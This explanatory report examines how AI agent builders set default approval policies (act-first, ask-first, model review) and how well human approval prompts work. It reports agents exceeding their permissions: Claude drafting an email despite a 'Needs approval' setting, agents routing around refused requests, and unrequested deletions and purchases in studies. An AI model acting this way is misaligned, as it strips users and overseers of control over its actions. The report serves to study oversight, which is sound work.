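# Default settings in AI agent builders: how they settle value trade-offs, and who should answer for them

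## What an agent builder is and what its defaults decide

An agent builder is a product that companies and individuals use to make their own AI agents, usually without writing code. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it search files, read a calendar, send a message or change a record, while a plain chatbot can only answer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that combine a large language model with ordinary software to call and run outside tools.

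Every agent builder ships with default settings. They determine, for example, whether an agent sends an email at once or waits for approval, and how many of a company's files it can search. These defaults apply to anyone who never opens the settings page, and they also affect everyone the agent writes to or reads about.

### A support agent, and the people around it

Suppose a small company sells coffee machines, and its head of customer support wants an agent to answer routine emails. She describes the job in a few sentences, connects the support mailbox and the company's shared drive (manuals, warranty terms, years of old correspondence), and publishes the agent to her team. A customer writes that the water tank of a new machine arrived cracked. The model reads the message and requests a search of the drive for the warranty terms. The builder's software runs the search and returns the results.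 The model requests one of the files, reads it, and then requests to send an email offering a new tank.

Each of these requests is a tool call. The model only produces the request. The software around it does the searching or sending, so it can run the call, hold it for a person to approve, or refuse it. Searching and opening files change nothing, but sending the email is a write action, which is a tool call that changes something. Editing, buying and deleting are also write actions.

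The drive and the mailbox may come from different companies, and an agent needs a way to connect to both. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool's provider publishes a list of the tool's actions in a form that any compatible agent can read and call. These lists can be very long. Microsoft (2026) said on a July 2026 earnings call that its business software, Dynamics 365, offers agents over 650,000 MCP actions. No one is going to write a rule for each action, so a general setting has to cover those without one.

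OpenAI's workspace agents are a real example. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), a person describes a job or uploads a file, and ChatGPT helps define the steps and connect the tools. OpenAI's sales team uses one to research possible customers and draft follow-up emails in a salesperson's inbox.

Several parties have a stake in how the coffee company's agent behaves. The platform is the company behind the agent builder. The maker is the person who configures the agent, here the head of support. The administrator, perhaps an IT manager, sets rules for all agents in the organisation. The user is whoever runs the agent, for instance a colleague on the evening shift who has never seen its settings. A third party is someone who neither made nor runs the agent but is affected by its actions. Examples include the customer with the cracked tank and a former customer whose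 angry letter about a refund is still on the shared drive, and who does not know that an agent can now read it.

One person can hold several of these roles (a sole trader may be maker, administrator and user at once), and in larger organisations the roles become hard to separate. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, makers can choose whether the agent opens an app with the account of each person who runs it or with one shared account. If the head of support lends the agent her account, the evening colleague may be able to use the agent to reach files that only she has permission to open. OpenAI warns makers about this risk.

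### What counts as a default

A default is the value that a setting takes when nobody entitled to change it has chosen another. The same value can therefore be a default for one person and a fixed feature for someone else. In OpenAI's builder, write actions start at "Always ask", and for some apps the maker can change that. "Always ask" is then a default for the maker, but not for a colleague with chat-only access, who can view the agent's configuration but cannot edit it. If the maker deliberately chooses to keep "Always ask", the agent behaves as before, but it does so because of her choice rather than the platform's.

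A fixed limit leaves no alternative. An OpenAI workspace agent that operates in Slack, the workplace chat program, must use shared connections for all its apps, and a maker who dislikes this can only keep the agent out of Slack. Some settings called limits are strictly defaults, because someone can change them. Microsoft planned to switch on usage-based billing for its Copilot Business licences on 1 December 2026, with a spending limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, as Millward reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). The resellers who manage these licences can adjust that limit, or turn the billing off by setting it to zero.

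Recommendations are weaker than defaults because they change nothing by themselves. OpenAI advises makers to connect shared apps through a service account (an account that belongs to a system instead of a person), but a maker can ignore the advice and use a personal account. OpenAI also offers templates for finance, sales and marketing, with built-in skills and suggested tools. The maker chooses the template, but anything in it that she leaves unchanged works as a default, though she may feel that she chose that too.

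A trained habit of the model is harder to pin down. This is a tendency produced by training, such as checking with the user before doing something drastic or apologising at length. No menu lists such habits, and they hold only most of the time. They can also be hard to tell apart from other hidden mechanisms. When Michael and Roesner tried out Anthropic's assistant Claude in May and June 2026, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. Michael and Roesner attribute this to a second AI model that reviews tool calls without telling the user, though they had no access to the product's internal workings. Whatever the cause, a person relying on the settings page would have wrongly expected Claude to ask first.

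### Which layer wins

Defaults can sit at several layers, and different people control them.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it might hold for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained the model | A habit of offering a replacement before a refund |
| Platform | The company behind the agent builder | New agents ask before every write action |
| Organisation | The administrator | New agents in this company start with the support folder only |
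| Agent | The maker | This agent sends emails without asking |
| Session | The user | For this run, ask before each email |

The model layer's habits are defaults only in a loose sense, since nobody can switch them off in a menu, but they shape what the agent does wherever the other layers leave something unspecified. In those other layers, software usually lets a more specific setting override a more general one, so a choice for this run overrides a choice for this agent, which overrides a value for the whole company. With limits, the more general level restricts what can be chosen at the more specific one. In ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, for example, administrators can control which tools and actions each group of people can use, and a maker cannot give an agent a tool that the administrator has withheld.

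Specificity does not settle every conflict, because the layers belong to people with different interests. Docker, a software company that also offers a program for running agents, has written down an unusually exact order. Docker's *Permissions* covers a session's "safety mode", which determines which tool calls run without a prompt when no specific rule applies. When a new session starts, the program checks seven sources in order and uses the first one that holds a value. The user controls the first four: two kinds of instruction typed in for this run, an option saved under a shortcut, and a general settings file. The next two are set by the agent's author (Docker's word for the maker), one for the particular agent and one for the whole configuration. The last is Docker's own default, which lets tools that only read run freely, while all other tools require a prompt.

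When two settings come from the same owner, the more specific one takes precedence. When they come from different owners, the user's setting takes precedence even if it is less specific, so a preference that the user once saved for all agents overrides what the author wrote for this one. Docker states the principle as "author defaults never outrank you", and gives the practical reason that the user may have pulled the configuration from a web address.

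This protects only users who have set a preference. Say the head of support ships her agent in the mode that runs every tool call without prompting the user, which Docker permits. A colleague who once saved the strictest mode in his own settings will see prompts, but one who never changed the settings will see none and in effect accepts the level of risk she chose. Docker tells people to review other people's configurations before running them, or to set their own mode.

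The principle also doesn't extend to rules about particular tools. Docker's program merges the author's rules with the user's. It blocks a tool if either side denies it, and otherwise lets the tool run if either side allows it. So if the head of support adds a rule that allows the email tool by name, even the careful colleague gets no prompt before an email goes out, unless he writes a rule to deny the tool. A user who has read only the sentence about never being outranked could easily miss this.

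Docker's list has no organisation layer, and its order is only one possible design. In OpenAI's workspace agents, the maker sets the approval rule in the builder and a chat-only user cannot edit it, so the maker's choice takes precedence. A company may well want this, so that its evening shift cannot loosen restrictions set by the head of support, but someone who downloads a stranger's agent wants their own settings to override the maker's.

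### How a setting settles a trade-off

If the support agent sends its emails immediately (act-first), the customer with the cracked tank gets an answer at eleven at night. If a person must approve each email (ask-first), the customer waits until morning and the review takes staff time, but the reviewer may notice that the agent has promised a refund the company doesn't give or has quoted the former customer's letter. The choice trades speed and staff time against safety and privacy. Somebody at the platform had to rank these values to ship the product, but the label "Always ask" on a settings page doesn't show how they were ranked.

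A little arithmetic makes the hidden ranking visible. Let *c* be the cost of one approval, *p* the chance that an email is harmful, *d* the chance that the person approving it notices, and *h* the harm that a bad email does. Asking is worth the trouble when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

In an invented example, an approval takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, worth 25 cents. One email in 500 is harmful, and the approver catches half of those. Each approval then has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping a harmful email, so asking is worthwhile if a harmful email does more than $250 of harm on average. A platform that makes act-first the default assumes, for everyone who keeps it, that the harm is smaller than that. The assumption may be fine for order confirmations and quite wrong for a clinic that emails test results, yet both start from the same setting.

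Michael and Roesner similarly argue that any single security rule applied to all of a product's users will be wrong for some of them. Their example is a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website other than a recognised airline's. The rule gets in the way of a traveller who wants to book through a small specialist agency, and it doesn't protect someone who never wants those details shared at all.

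The terms of the inequality also affect different people. The coffee company bears *c*, the burden of approving, while much of *h* may fall on third parties, who have no account with the platform and so can't change its settings. The same is true of the agent's retrieval scope, the range of data it may search and read. Searching the whole drive makes the agent more likely to find the old memo that answers the customer's question, but also more likely to find the former customer's letter.

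Defaults also settle trade-offs outside safety. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a setting called Auto, which picks an AI model for each Copilot task by "balancing quality, speed, and cost". Employees can choose a model themselves, within their organisation's policy, but those who use Auto accept Microsoft's weighting of the three.

### How many agents one decision reaches

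On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for tracking agents, since its launch that May. In late July the company had counted nearly 40 million, across tens of thousands of customers. The totals cover more than one agent builder, because Agent 365 also registers agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Databricks and others. When a company connects one of those platforms, the agents it already had there are registered too. Registration is also weak evidence of use. After the July figure came out, Office 365 for IT Pros asked how many of the agents were doing useful work, in *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026).

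Counts of agents that people built with one company's tools are scarcer and older. Cloud Wars reported, citing Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, that customers had created three million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio in a single fiscal year, apparently the one that ended in June 2025. Some months later, Microsoft claimed that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with its Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026*. It seems safe to assume that the number of agents built on a large platform is in the millions.

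On a hypothetical platform, one million makers have each built one agent, and the default lets agents send email without asking first. If 95% of makers keep that default, the platform's choice applies to 950,000 agents. At 70% it applies to 700,000, and at 40% to 400,000. If each of these agents sends 20 emails a day, the totals are 19 million, 14 million and 8 million emails a day that no one at the sending company has approved. The real share of makers who keep such defaults has to be measured, and it differs a good deal between products.

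Some of those agents would act first even without the default, because their makers would have chosen that setting anyway. Suppose 30% of makers would do so if the builder made everyone choose. The default is then responsible for 650,000 act-first agents in the first case, 400,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. Moving from a 40% keep rate to 95% multiplies this count by 6.5, but multiplies the simple count by only about 2.4, so the rate at which people keep a default is worth measuring with some care.

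Even the lowest of these figures far exceeds the number of agents that anyone else in the chain can affect. Levi Strauss, which Microsoft cited in July as a large customer, has more than 1,000 agents. An administrator who changed a rule for every agent in a company that size would affect about a thousand, while a maker who changed a setting would usually affect one.

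## Act first, ask first, or let a second model decide

An agent builder can let tool calls run immediately (act-first) or require a person to approve each one at a permission prompt (ask-first). Under a third approval policy, model review, a second AI model reads the request and allows or blocks it. Most products let people mix these policies, so an agent can search files freely but ask before it sends an email.

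Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can act without asking, ask first, or let a second model decide. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls these settings "bypass permissions", "Manual" and "auto mode". During 2026, Anthropic changed the default from Manual to auto mode.

### What each policy gives up

Acting first gives users no chance to stop a bad action. Asking first slows the work and rules out most tasks that have to run unattended. It can also lead people to let the agent act without asking at all. Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), and some developers responded by disabling the permission checks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

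A second model that reviews an agent's actions can be too permissive or too strict. Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that its second model, called the classifier, may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little context about the user's systems. It may also block harmless actions, and the checks can add a little cost and delay.

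The software developer Simon Willison objected on launch day that protections relying on AI are non-deterministic, so they may not catch the same thing every time. He also noticed that the default rules let an agent install any software package a project lists. Those rules would not stop an attacker who had tampered with a package for which the project had not specified an exact version. Willison wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, a closed environment that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

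In an engineering post, Anthropic agreed that sandboxes are safe but called them high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Willison's preference makes more sense for a programming agent than for the coffee company's support agent, which has to send emails. Once the sandbox allows connections to the email service, fixed rules about connections can't block a bad email without also blocking good ones.

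In Claude Code, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, according to Anthropic's September documentation. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in a file or on a web page can't manipulate the reviewing model directly. The model therefore misses any information that appears only in the results. A reviewer built this way could read the support agent's email to the customer with the cracked tank, but it couldn't detect that one of the sentences came from the former customer's angry letter.

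Products also differ in what happens after an action is blocked. In Claude Code, the agent usually tries another approach, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to permission prompts. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a version for Claude Managed Agents, the company's service for hosting developers' agents, with three outcomes: the call runs, the server denies it, or the session pauses for a person to decide because the server could not. The developer's own program cannot override a denial.

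People may not know that a product they use has model review, as Michael and Roesner suspected after Claude drafted an email without approval.

### Permission, clarification and plans

A permission prompt and a clarifying question look alike on the screen but have different causes. The software shows a permission prompt, such as "May I send this email?", because a rule covers the tool, however confident the model is. The model asks a clarifying question, such as "Does she have the one-litre or the two-litre tank?", because it doesn't know what the person wants. An ask-first agent can therefore follow its rule and still ask permission to send the wrong tank. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) treats knowing when to stop and ask as part of understanding the user's goal, and describes that as one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

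Claude Code's auto mode removes most permission prompts and also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. Someone who switches to it to avoid the prompts will probably get fewer questions too.

The difference also matters to a maker who types "always ask before offering a refund" into an agent's instructions. That is a request, which the model usually follows. In a 1 September roadmap entry for its agent builder, Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2026) described a switch that makers can set for each tool. When it is on, every call to that tool waits for a person "independent of the agent's instructions". Claude Code offers something between a request and a switch. If a user writes "don't push" (don't upload the code), its classifier treats the sentence as a reason to block uploads until the user lifts the restriction.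 But the sentence can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, and Anthropic recommends a written rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

Approval can also cover a whole plan. In November 2025 Anthropic added a "Follow a plan" option to Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the user approves the plan once and the agent carries out the entire workflow within the plan's boundaries without asking again.

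Suppose the coffee company's agent plans to email 40 owners of machines from a faulty batch. At 30 seconds each, approving the emails one by one takes 20 minutes, while reading the plan takes perhaps two. In the plan, the head of support can catch the wrong recipients or too generous an offer, but not a bad sentence in the thirty-first email, because the agent hasn't written it yet.

Approving a plan may also change the approval policy for everything that follows. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user's options include "Yes, and use auto mode" and approving each edit separately. Copilot Studio's switch has a narrower shortcut that lets a person approve a tool for the rest of the session.

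### How platforms sort tool calls

Few platforms apply one default policy to all tool calls. The most common division is between reading and writing. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) presents human approval of write actions as a safety control that agent makers can change. Depending on the app, they can choose "Never ask" or set a custom rule for particular actions.

GitLab, a platform where teams store and build software, has a similar default for its Duo agents, although the feature is still in beta. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, tools that read run without approval, while tools that write or delete need it. But according to the same page, any tool without a configured rule defaults to "Always Allow". These statements conflict for write tools, so a careful administrator would set the rule by hand.

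Other defaults depend on who provides the tool. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's built-in tools, including one that runs shell commands, run without approval by default, but tools from an MCP server need approval. Anthropic explains that the owner of an MCP server can add tools later, and these should not start running in a developer's product without approval.

Microsoft designed Microsoft 365 Copilot to ask users before it sends data to a plugin, to prevent unintended consequences in outside systems. The prompt normally includes an "always allow" button if the request only fetches something, but not if it creates, changes or deletes something. The plugin's developer can reverse either default, so someone outside the user's company may decide whether the user can turn off the prompt.

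OpenAI's programming interface (API), through which developers build on its models, also requests approval by default before sending data to an outside MCP server. But the first sample in OpenAI's guide for developers sets approval to "never". OpenAI explains that the sample only queries its own public documentation, and tells developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. That explanation is fair for that server, but a later sample, which reads a person's Google Calendar, uses the same setting without any explanation. The motive may be practical, since with approval on, the program would have to respond to an approval request before it got an answer. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI gives reduced latency as the reason to skip approvals for a server that the developer trusts. Still, a developer who copies either sample and changes the server address has switched off a protection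 that OpenAI describes as the default.

Glean, a workplace search company with its own agent builder, splits the decision between two people. According to Glean's *Run tools without user confirmation*, an administrator decides whether a tool is eligible to run without confirmation, and the agent's maker decides whether a particular step runs it that way. For new MCP tools that write data, the administrator's setting starts at "Allowed" and the maker's box starts unticked, so a new agent asks for confirmation. Glean warns that eligibility doesn't automatically exclude destructive tools. Unless the administrator has changed the setting, the maker can let an agent delete or archive records without asking by ticking one box.

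Two smaller products let new agents act without asking by default. According to Agenta's *Control what an agent can do*, a new agent starts on "Allow all", although the same menu has an "Allow reads" option that makes the agent ask before write actions. New HiveMQ agents, which work with data from factories and other industrial sites, execute every action immediately unless their maker changes the setting. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* also advises requiring explicit approval for actions such as stopping a production line, deleting records and writing to customers.

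| Product | Runs without approval by default | Waits for a person by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | Reads | Write actions in apps | Maker, for some apps |
| OpenAI API, outside tools | Nothing | Every call that shares data | Developer |
| Anthropic: Claude Managed Agents, set up through the API | Built-in tools | MCP tools | Developer |
| Anthropic: Claude Code, interactive sessions | Most reads, edits in the project folder, and whatever the second model allows | Calls under an explicit "ask" rule, and all calls that need approval after repeated blocks | User or administrator |
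| Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins | Nothing at first | Every call, though users can silence prompts for reads | Plugin developer, for the "always allow" button |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Tools that the maker has not switched to approval | Tools that the maker has switched | Maker |
| Glean agents | Reads | Write tools | Maker, if the administrator has left the tool eligible |
| GitLab Duo | Reads | Writes and deletions | Group owner; a project can only be stricter |
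| HiveMQ | Everything | Nothing | Maker |
| Agenta | Everything | Nothing | Maker |

### Three hard cases

The division between reading and writing treats reading as harmless. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in a file named .env, and a rule about write actions doesn't cover opening it, because that changes nothing. Claude Code's classifier lets the agent read the file and send a key to the service it belongs to, but blocks the agent from printing a working key in the conversation or sending it elsewhere. This is reasonable for a programmer whose own keys are in the file.

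It suits a shared agent less well. If the evening colleague asks the support agent about overtime and gets an answer drawn from a salary file, the harm is done before the agent takes any write action.

A read can also send information out. When an agent searches an outside supplier's catalogue for "tank for Mrs Okafor, 12 Mill Lane", the supplier receives her name and address. OpenAI's API default and Microsoft's plugin prompt both require approval for sharing data with an outside service, so they cover this search, but a rule limited to write actions does not.

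Anthropic has narrowed its own exemption for reading. From 23 September, shell commands that only read also wait for the classifier wherever the check runs on Anthropic's servers, according to the Claude Code release log (Anthropic, 2026).

Agents can also ask for confirmation unnecessarily when a write is easy to undo. Microsoft gives the example of a plugin that creates a reminder. Because the request creates something, Copilot asks every time, and users can't turn off the prompt unless the plugin's developer marks the action as inconsequential. The harm *h* in *p* × *d* × *h* > *c* is close to zero for an unwanted reminder, so the prompt is hardly ever worth the interruption.

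HiveMQ suggests two questions that sort such cases better than the word "write" does: can someone restore the previous state, and how quickly, and will anything outside the platform act on the result before then? A draft email passes both tests, but a sent one fails the second. Claude Code's rules follow a similar logic. Edits to files in the project folder run without review, except for edits to a short list of protected files. The agent may delete jobs that it created earlier in the session, but the classifier blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began.

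The third case is a scheduled run at three in the morning, when nobody is available to answer. The effect of an ask-first setting then depends on how the product handles an unanswered prompt. Claude Managed Agents wait indefinitely, which is safe but leaves the job undone. HiveMQ's built-in fallback is to wait five minutes and then carry out the action as if a person had approved it, so overnight the setting only delays the action.

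HiveMQ's documentation is inconsistent. Under the "controlled" setting described there, an unapproved action never runs, but the built-in fallback also applies to controlled actions unless the maker sets the response to "reject", which HiveMQ recommends. For night runs, HiveMQ also suggests alerting someone on call or restricting the agent to staffed hours, and it reserves automatic continuation for actions where that is acceptable.

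Anthropic has mostly chosen to refuse the call and let the agent carry on. Since late September, if nobody answers a prompt about a dangerous deletion in Claude Code's auto or bypass mode within two minutes, the deletion is refused. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that immediately refuses any call that would otherwise stop at a prompt. Refusing a call may also leave a job half done.

Prompts can interrupt unattended runs. According to the release log, on 3 November Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before Claude Code sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later it replaced the prompt with an outright refusal of a much narrower set of commands, so that scheduled runs would no longer stop there.

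Glean has the maker settle the question while building the agent. If the maker ticks a box for a step, scheduled runs complete that step without asking for approval. This keeps the work moving, but the maker has approved a type of action without seeing the actual emails or tickets. OpenAI's workspace agents can also run on a schedule or start when another program calls them. A maker who wants such an agent to send anything overnight has a reason to choose "Never ask".

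OpenAI lets makers set action constraints, which are firmer than a blanket permission. For example, a maker can restrict an agent to emailing addresses at one domain, and the limit holds even when no one is monitoring the agent. This would suit an agent that writes to colleagues better than one that answers customers, whose addresses could be at any domain.

### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

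At the start of 2026, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". On 24 March the company released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan, with other business customers to follow within days. Anthropic said at the time that developers had to start the program with a special option and then select the mode, and that in the desktop app it stayed off until the organisation turned it on. On 10 July auto mode became available to all Claude Code users, but it was still optional.

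Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the computing the classifier uses.

Its main argument was that manual approval takes up developers' attention and time, because it requires them to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic also said that in its own tests the classifier had done at least as well as people at stopping dangerous actions. Vorwerck (2026) added in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a mode called Auto-review, which Anthropic used as a comparison in one of its tests.

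Users who read Anthropic's announcement, or a report such as 9to5Mac's *PSA*, had a week's notice. Others found out from the product. In a terminal (a text window for typing commands), a notice linking to the documentation appeared once, at the top of the first session that started in the new mode. In VS Code, a code editor, a card stayed on the screen until the user dismissed it.

Anthropic treated people differently according to what they had already chosen. Those who had saved another mode in their own settings saw a single question asking whether they wanted to switch, and kept their mode if they declined. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had set the mode for everyone. Anthropic moved everyone else to auto mode. That group included both people who had never thought about approvals and people who liked ask-first but had never saved it because it was already the default, and their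 settings files look the same.

Glean changed its own default in much the same way. It kept any value an administrator had stored for a tool, and most tools without a stored value switched to the new, more permissive setting.

The September documentation shows how changing a default can alter the effect of an older safeguard. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would switch on auto mode, so that a downloaded project can't loosen a user's controls. It then uses the built-in default instead of the mode saved in the user's own settings. On the plans covered in August, that default was now auto mode. As documented, a user who had saved Manual could therefore open such a project in a terminal and start in auto mode, which the safeguard was meant to prevent.

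In August, large organisations and people who use Claude through the API or cloud companies such as Amazon and Google kept the old default. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and promised to notify those on its Enterprise plan first. By 28 September, auto mode was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and with every provider, unless someone had configured another mode.

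On 29 September, Anthropic extended auto mode to some runs started by a script, with no person at the keyboard. These were mainly runs that went through other companies' clouds or had usage reporting turned off. On 16 October, Anthropic returned them to the ask-first setting. The release log doesn't include a reason for either change.

The change then spread beyond programming. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise organisations would follow after their administrators received an email. Anthropic said it had used what it learned from testing to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. An agent that edits a programmer's files makes different mistakes from one that answers a shop's customers, so results from the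 first are weaker evidence about the second.

By default, the Claude Managed Agents API still lets built-in tools run without approval and requires approval for MCP tools. Since 4 November, however, Claude Code's guided setup for these agents has set the built-in tools to model review, to match the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. Two developers can now build the same agent on the same service and start with different policies if one writes the configuration by hand and the other uses the guided setup.

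## Whether an approval prompt gives a person real control

A maker who leaves an agent set to ask first assumes that the person will see the requested action, understand what it will do, and refuse it if it is bad, so the prompt protects anyone the action would have harmed. Some legal duties of human oversight rest on the same reasoning.

In the inequality *p* × *d* × *h* > *c*, all of this is part of *d*, the chance that the approver catches a harmful action. Suppose people look properly at 80% of prompts, understand 80% of what they look at, and refuse 80% of the harmful actions they understand. Then *d* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so they let through nearly half of the harmful actions.

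### Seeing the action

Doubts about whether people pay attention to permission prompts are older than AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests, and other work showing that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. With agents, this is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people who face many prompts stop weighing each one.

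In March 2026, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't show it. If two in 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of all requests. The rise since March could also mean that the agent's requests had improved.

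Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly engage with some dialogues. But users often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and a single command gives them less to disagree with. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the same users would catch a dangerous plan.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behavior. They warn against treating a run of approvals as a standing preference, as a product might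 if it learned from past clicks.

In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges. A product that prompts for approval only for such actions may therefore get more careful answers than one that prompts for everything.

### Understanding it

A person can read an approval prompt without understanding what they are approving, especially when the prompt shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files (a few reports fall under both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the file.

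Users can't always tell what a command will do by reading the approval prompt more closely. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out a program's generated files and rebuild it. In one project, the clean-up command deletes only files that the computer can generate again. In another, the same command also deletes the source code and the project's history, because each project defines its own clean-up steps. The user would see the same approval prompt in both projects.

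A reviewing model that sees only the command has the same difficulty. In 682 test tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 19.7% when the agent needed no approval and in 14.8% under Claude Code's auto mode. They ran auto mode with a reviewing model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own. When they ran each command in a sealed copy of the project first and gave the reviewer a short report of its effects, the rate in Claude Code fell to 10.0%. They didn't test whether people would do better with such a report, and the method can't reverse anything that has already left the sealed copy, such as an email.

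The coffee company's support agent is an easier case in one respect, because a prompt can show the evening colleague the whole email that the customer with the cracked tank will receive. But unless he has read the former customer's letter, he is no more able than a reviewing model to spot a line from it.

People may also fail to notice that they haven't understood. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants oversee a programming agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect, and sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Judging finished work is different from granting permission, but a permission prompt also tends to look the same whether the action is good or bad.

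### Refusing it

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people supervise an assistant when its actions are easy to understand. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. Each of its 18 actions came with a plain description of the data, recipient or amount involved. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's private messages.

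One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions run and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote their own four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
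|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model passes some actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and when prompted they approved 133 of 199 requests for overreach. Their "allow" rules let through only another 15. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between this group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant, but the gap with the model group did not.

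It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. Selection may explain some of it, because people who had chosen "never" for an action saw no prompt for it, which left the more lenient people to answer. But it can't explain all of it, since the total in the table already includes everything that "never" blocked. Participants, including the rule-writers, reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

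Before the simulated day began, Yan asked all participants how the assistant should handle a few example actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" to an example was later prompted to approve or reject a matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

Overreach isn't always harmful, though. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, in which case they have exercised control by accepting an offer. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved the public post. Yan's figures therefore overstate how often people failed to protect themselves.

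Refusing a request may not give a person real control either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is often useful, but a refusal can mean more than one thing. If the head of support refuses an email that offers a refund, she may object to the wording or to any refund at all. Salerno and colleagues want products to let people say which they mean.

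### People against a reviewing model

Anthropic tested the whole chain at once in a study it published with the August change to Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

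Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). In 800 cases the model blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused one that the model allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline reflects differences between testers rather than changes in the same people as they tired, but it is still the pattern expected from approval fatigue.

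The commands were clearly dangerous, so poor understanding is unlikely to explain most of the misses. Many testers probably didn't read the prompt, or read it and approved anyway.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

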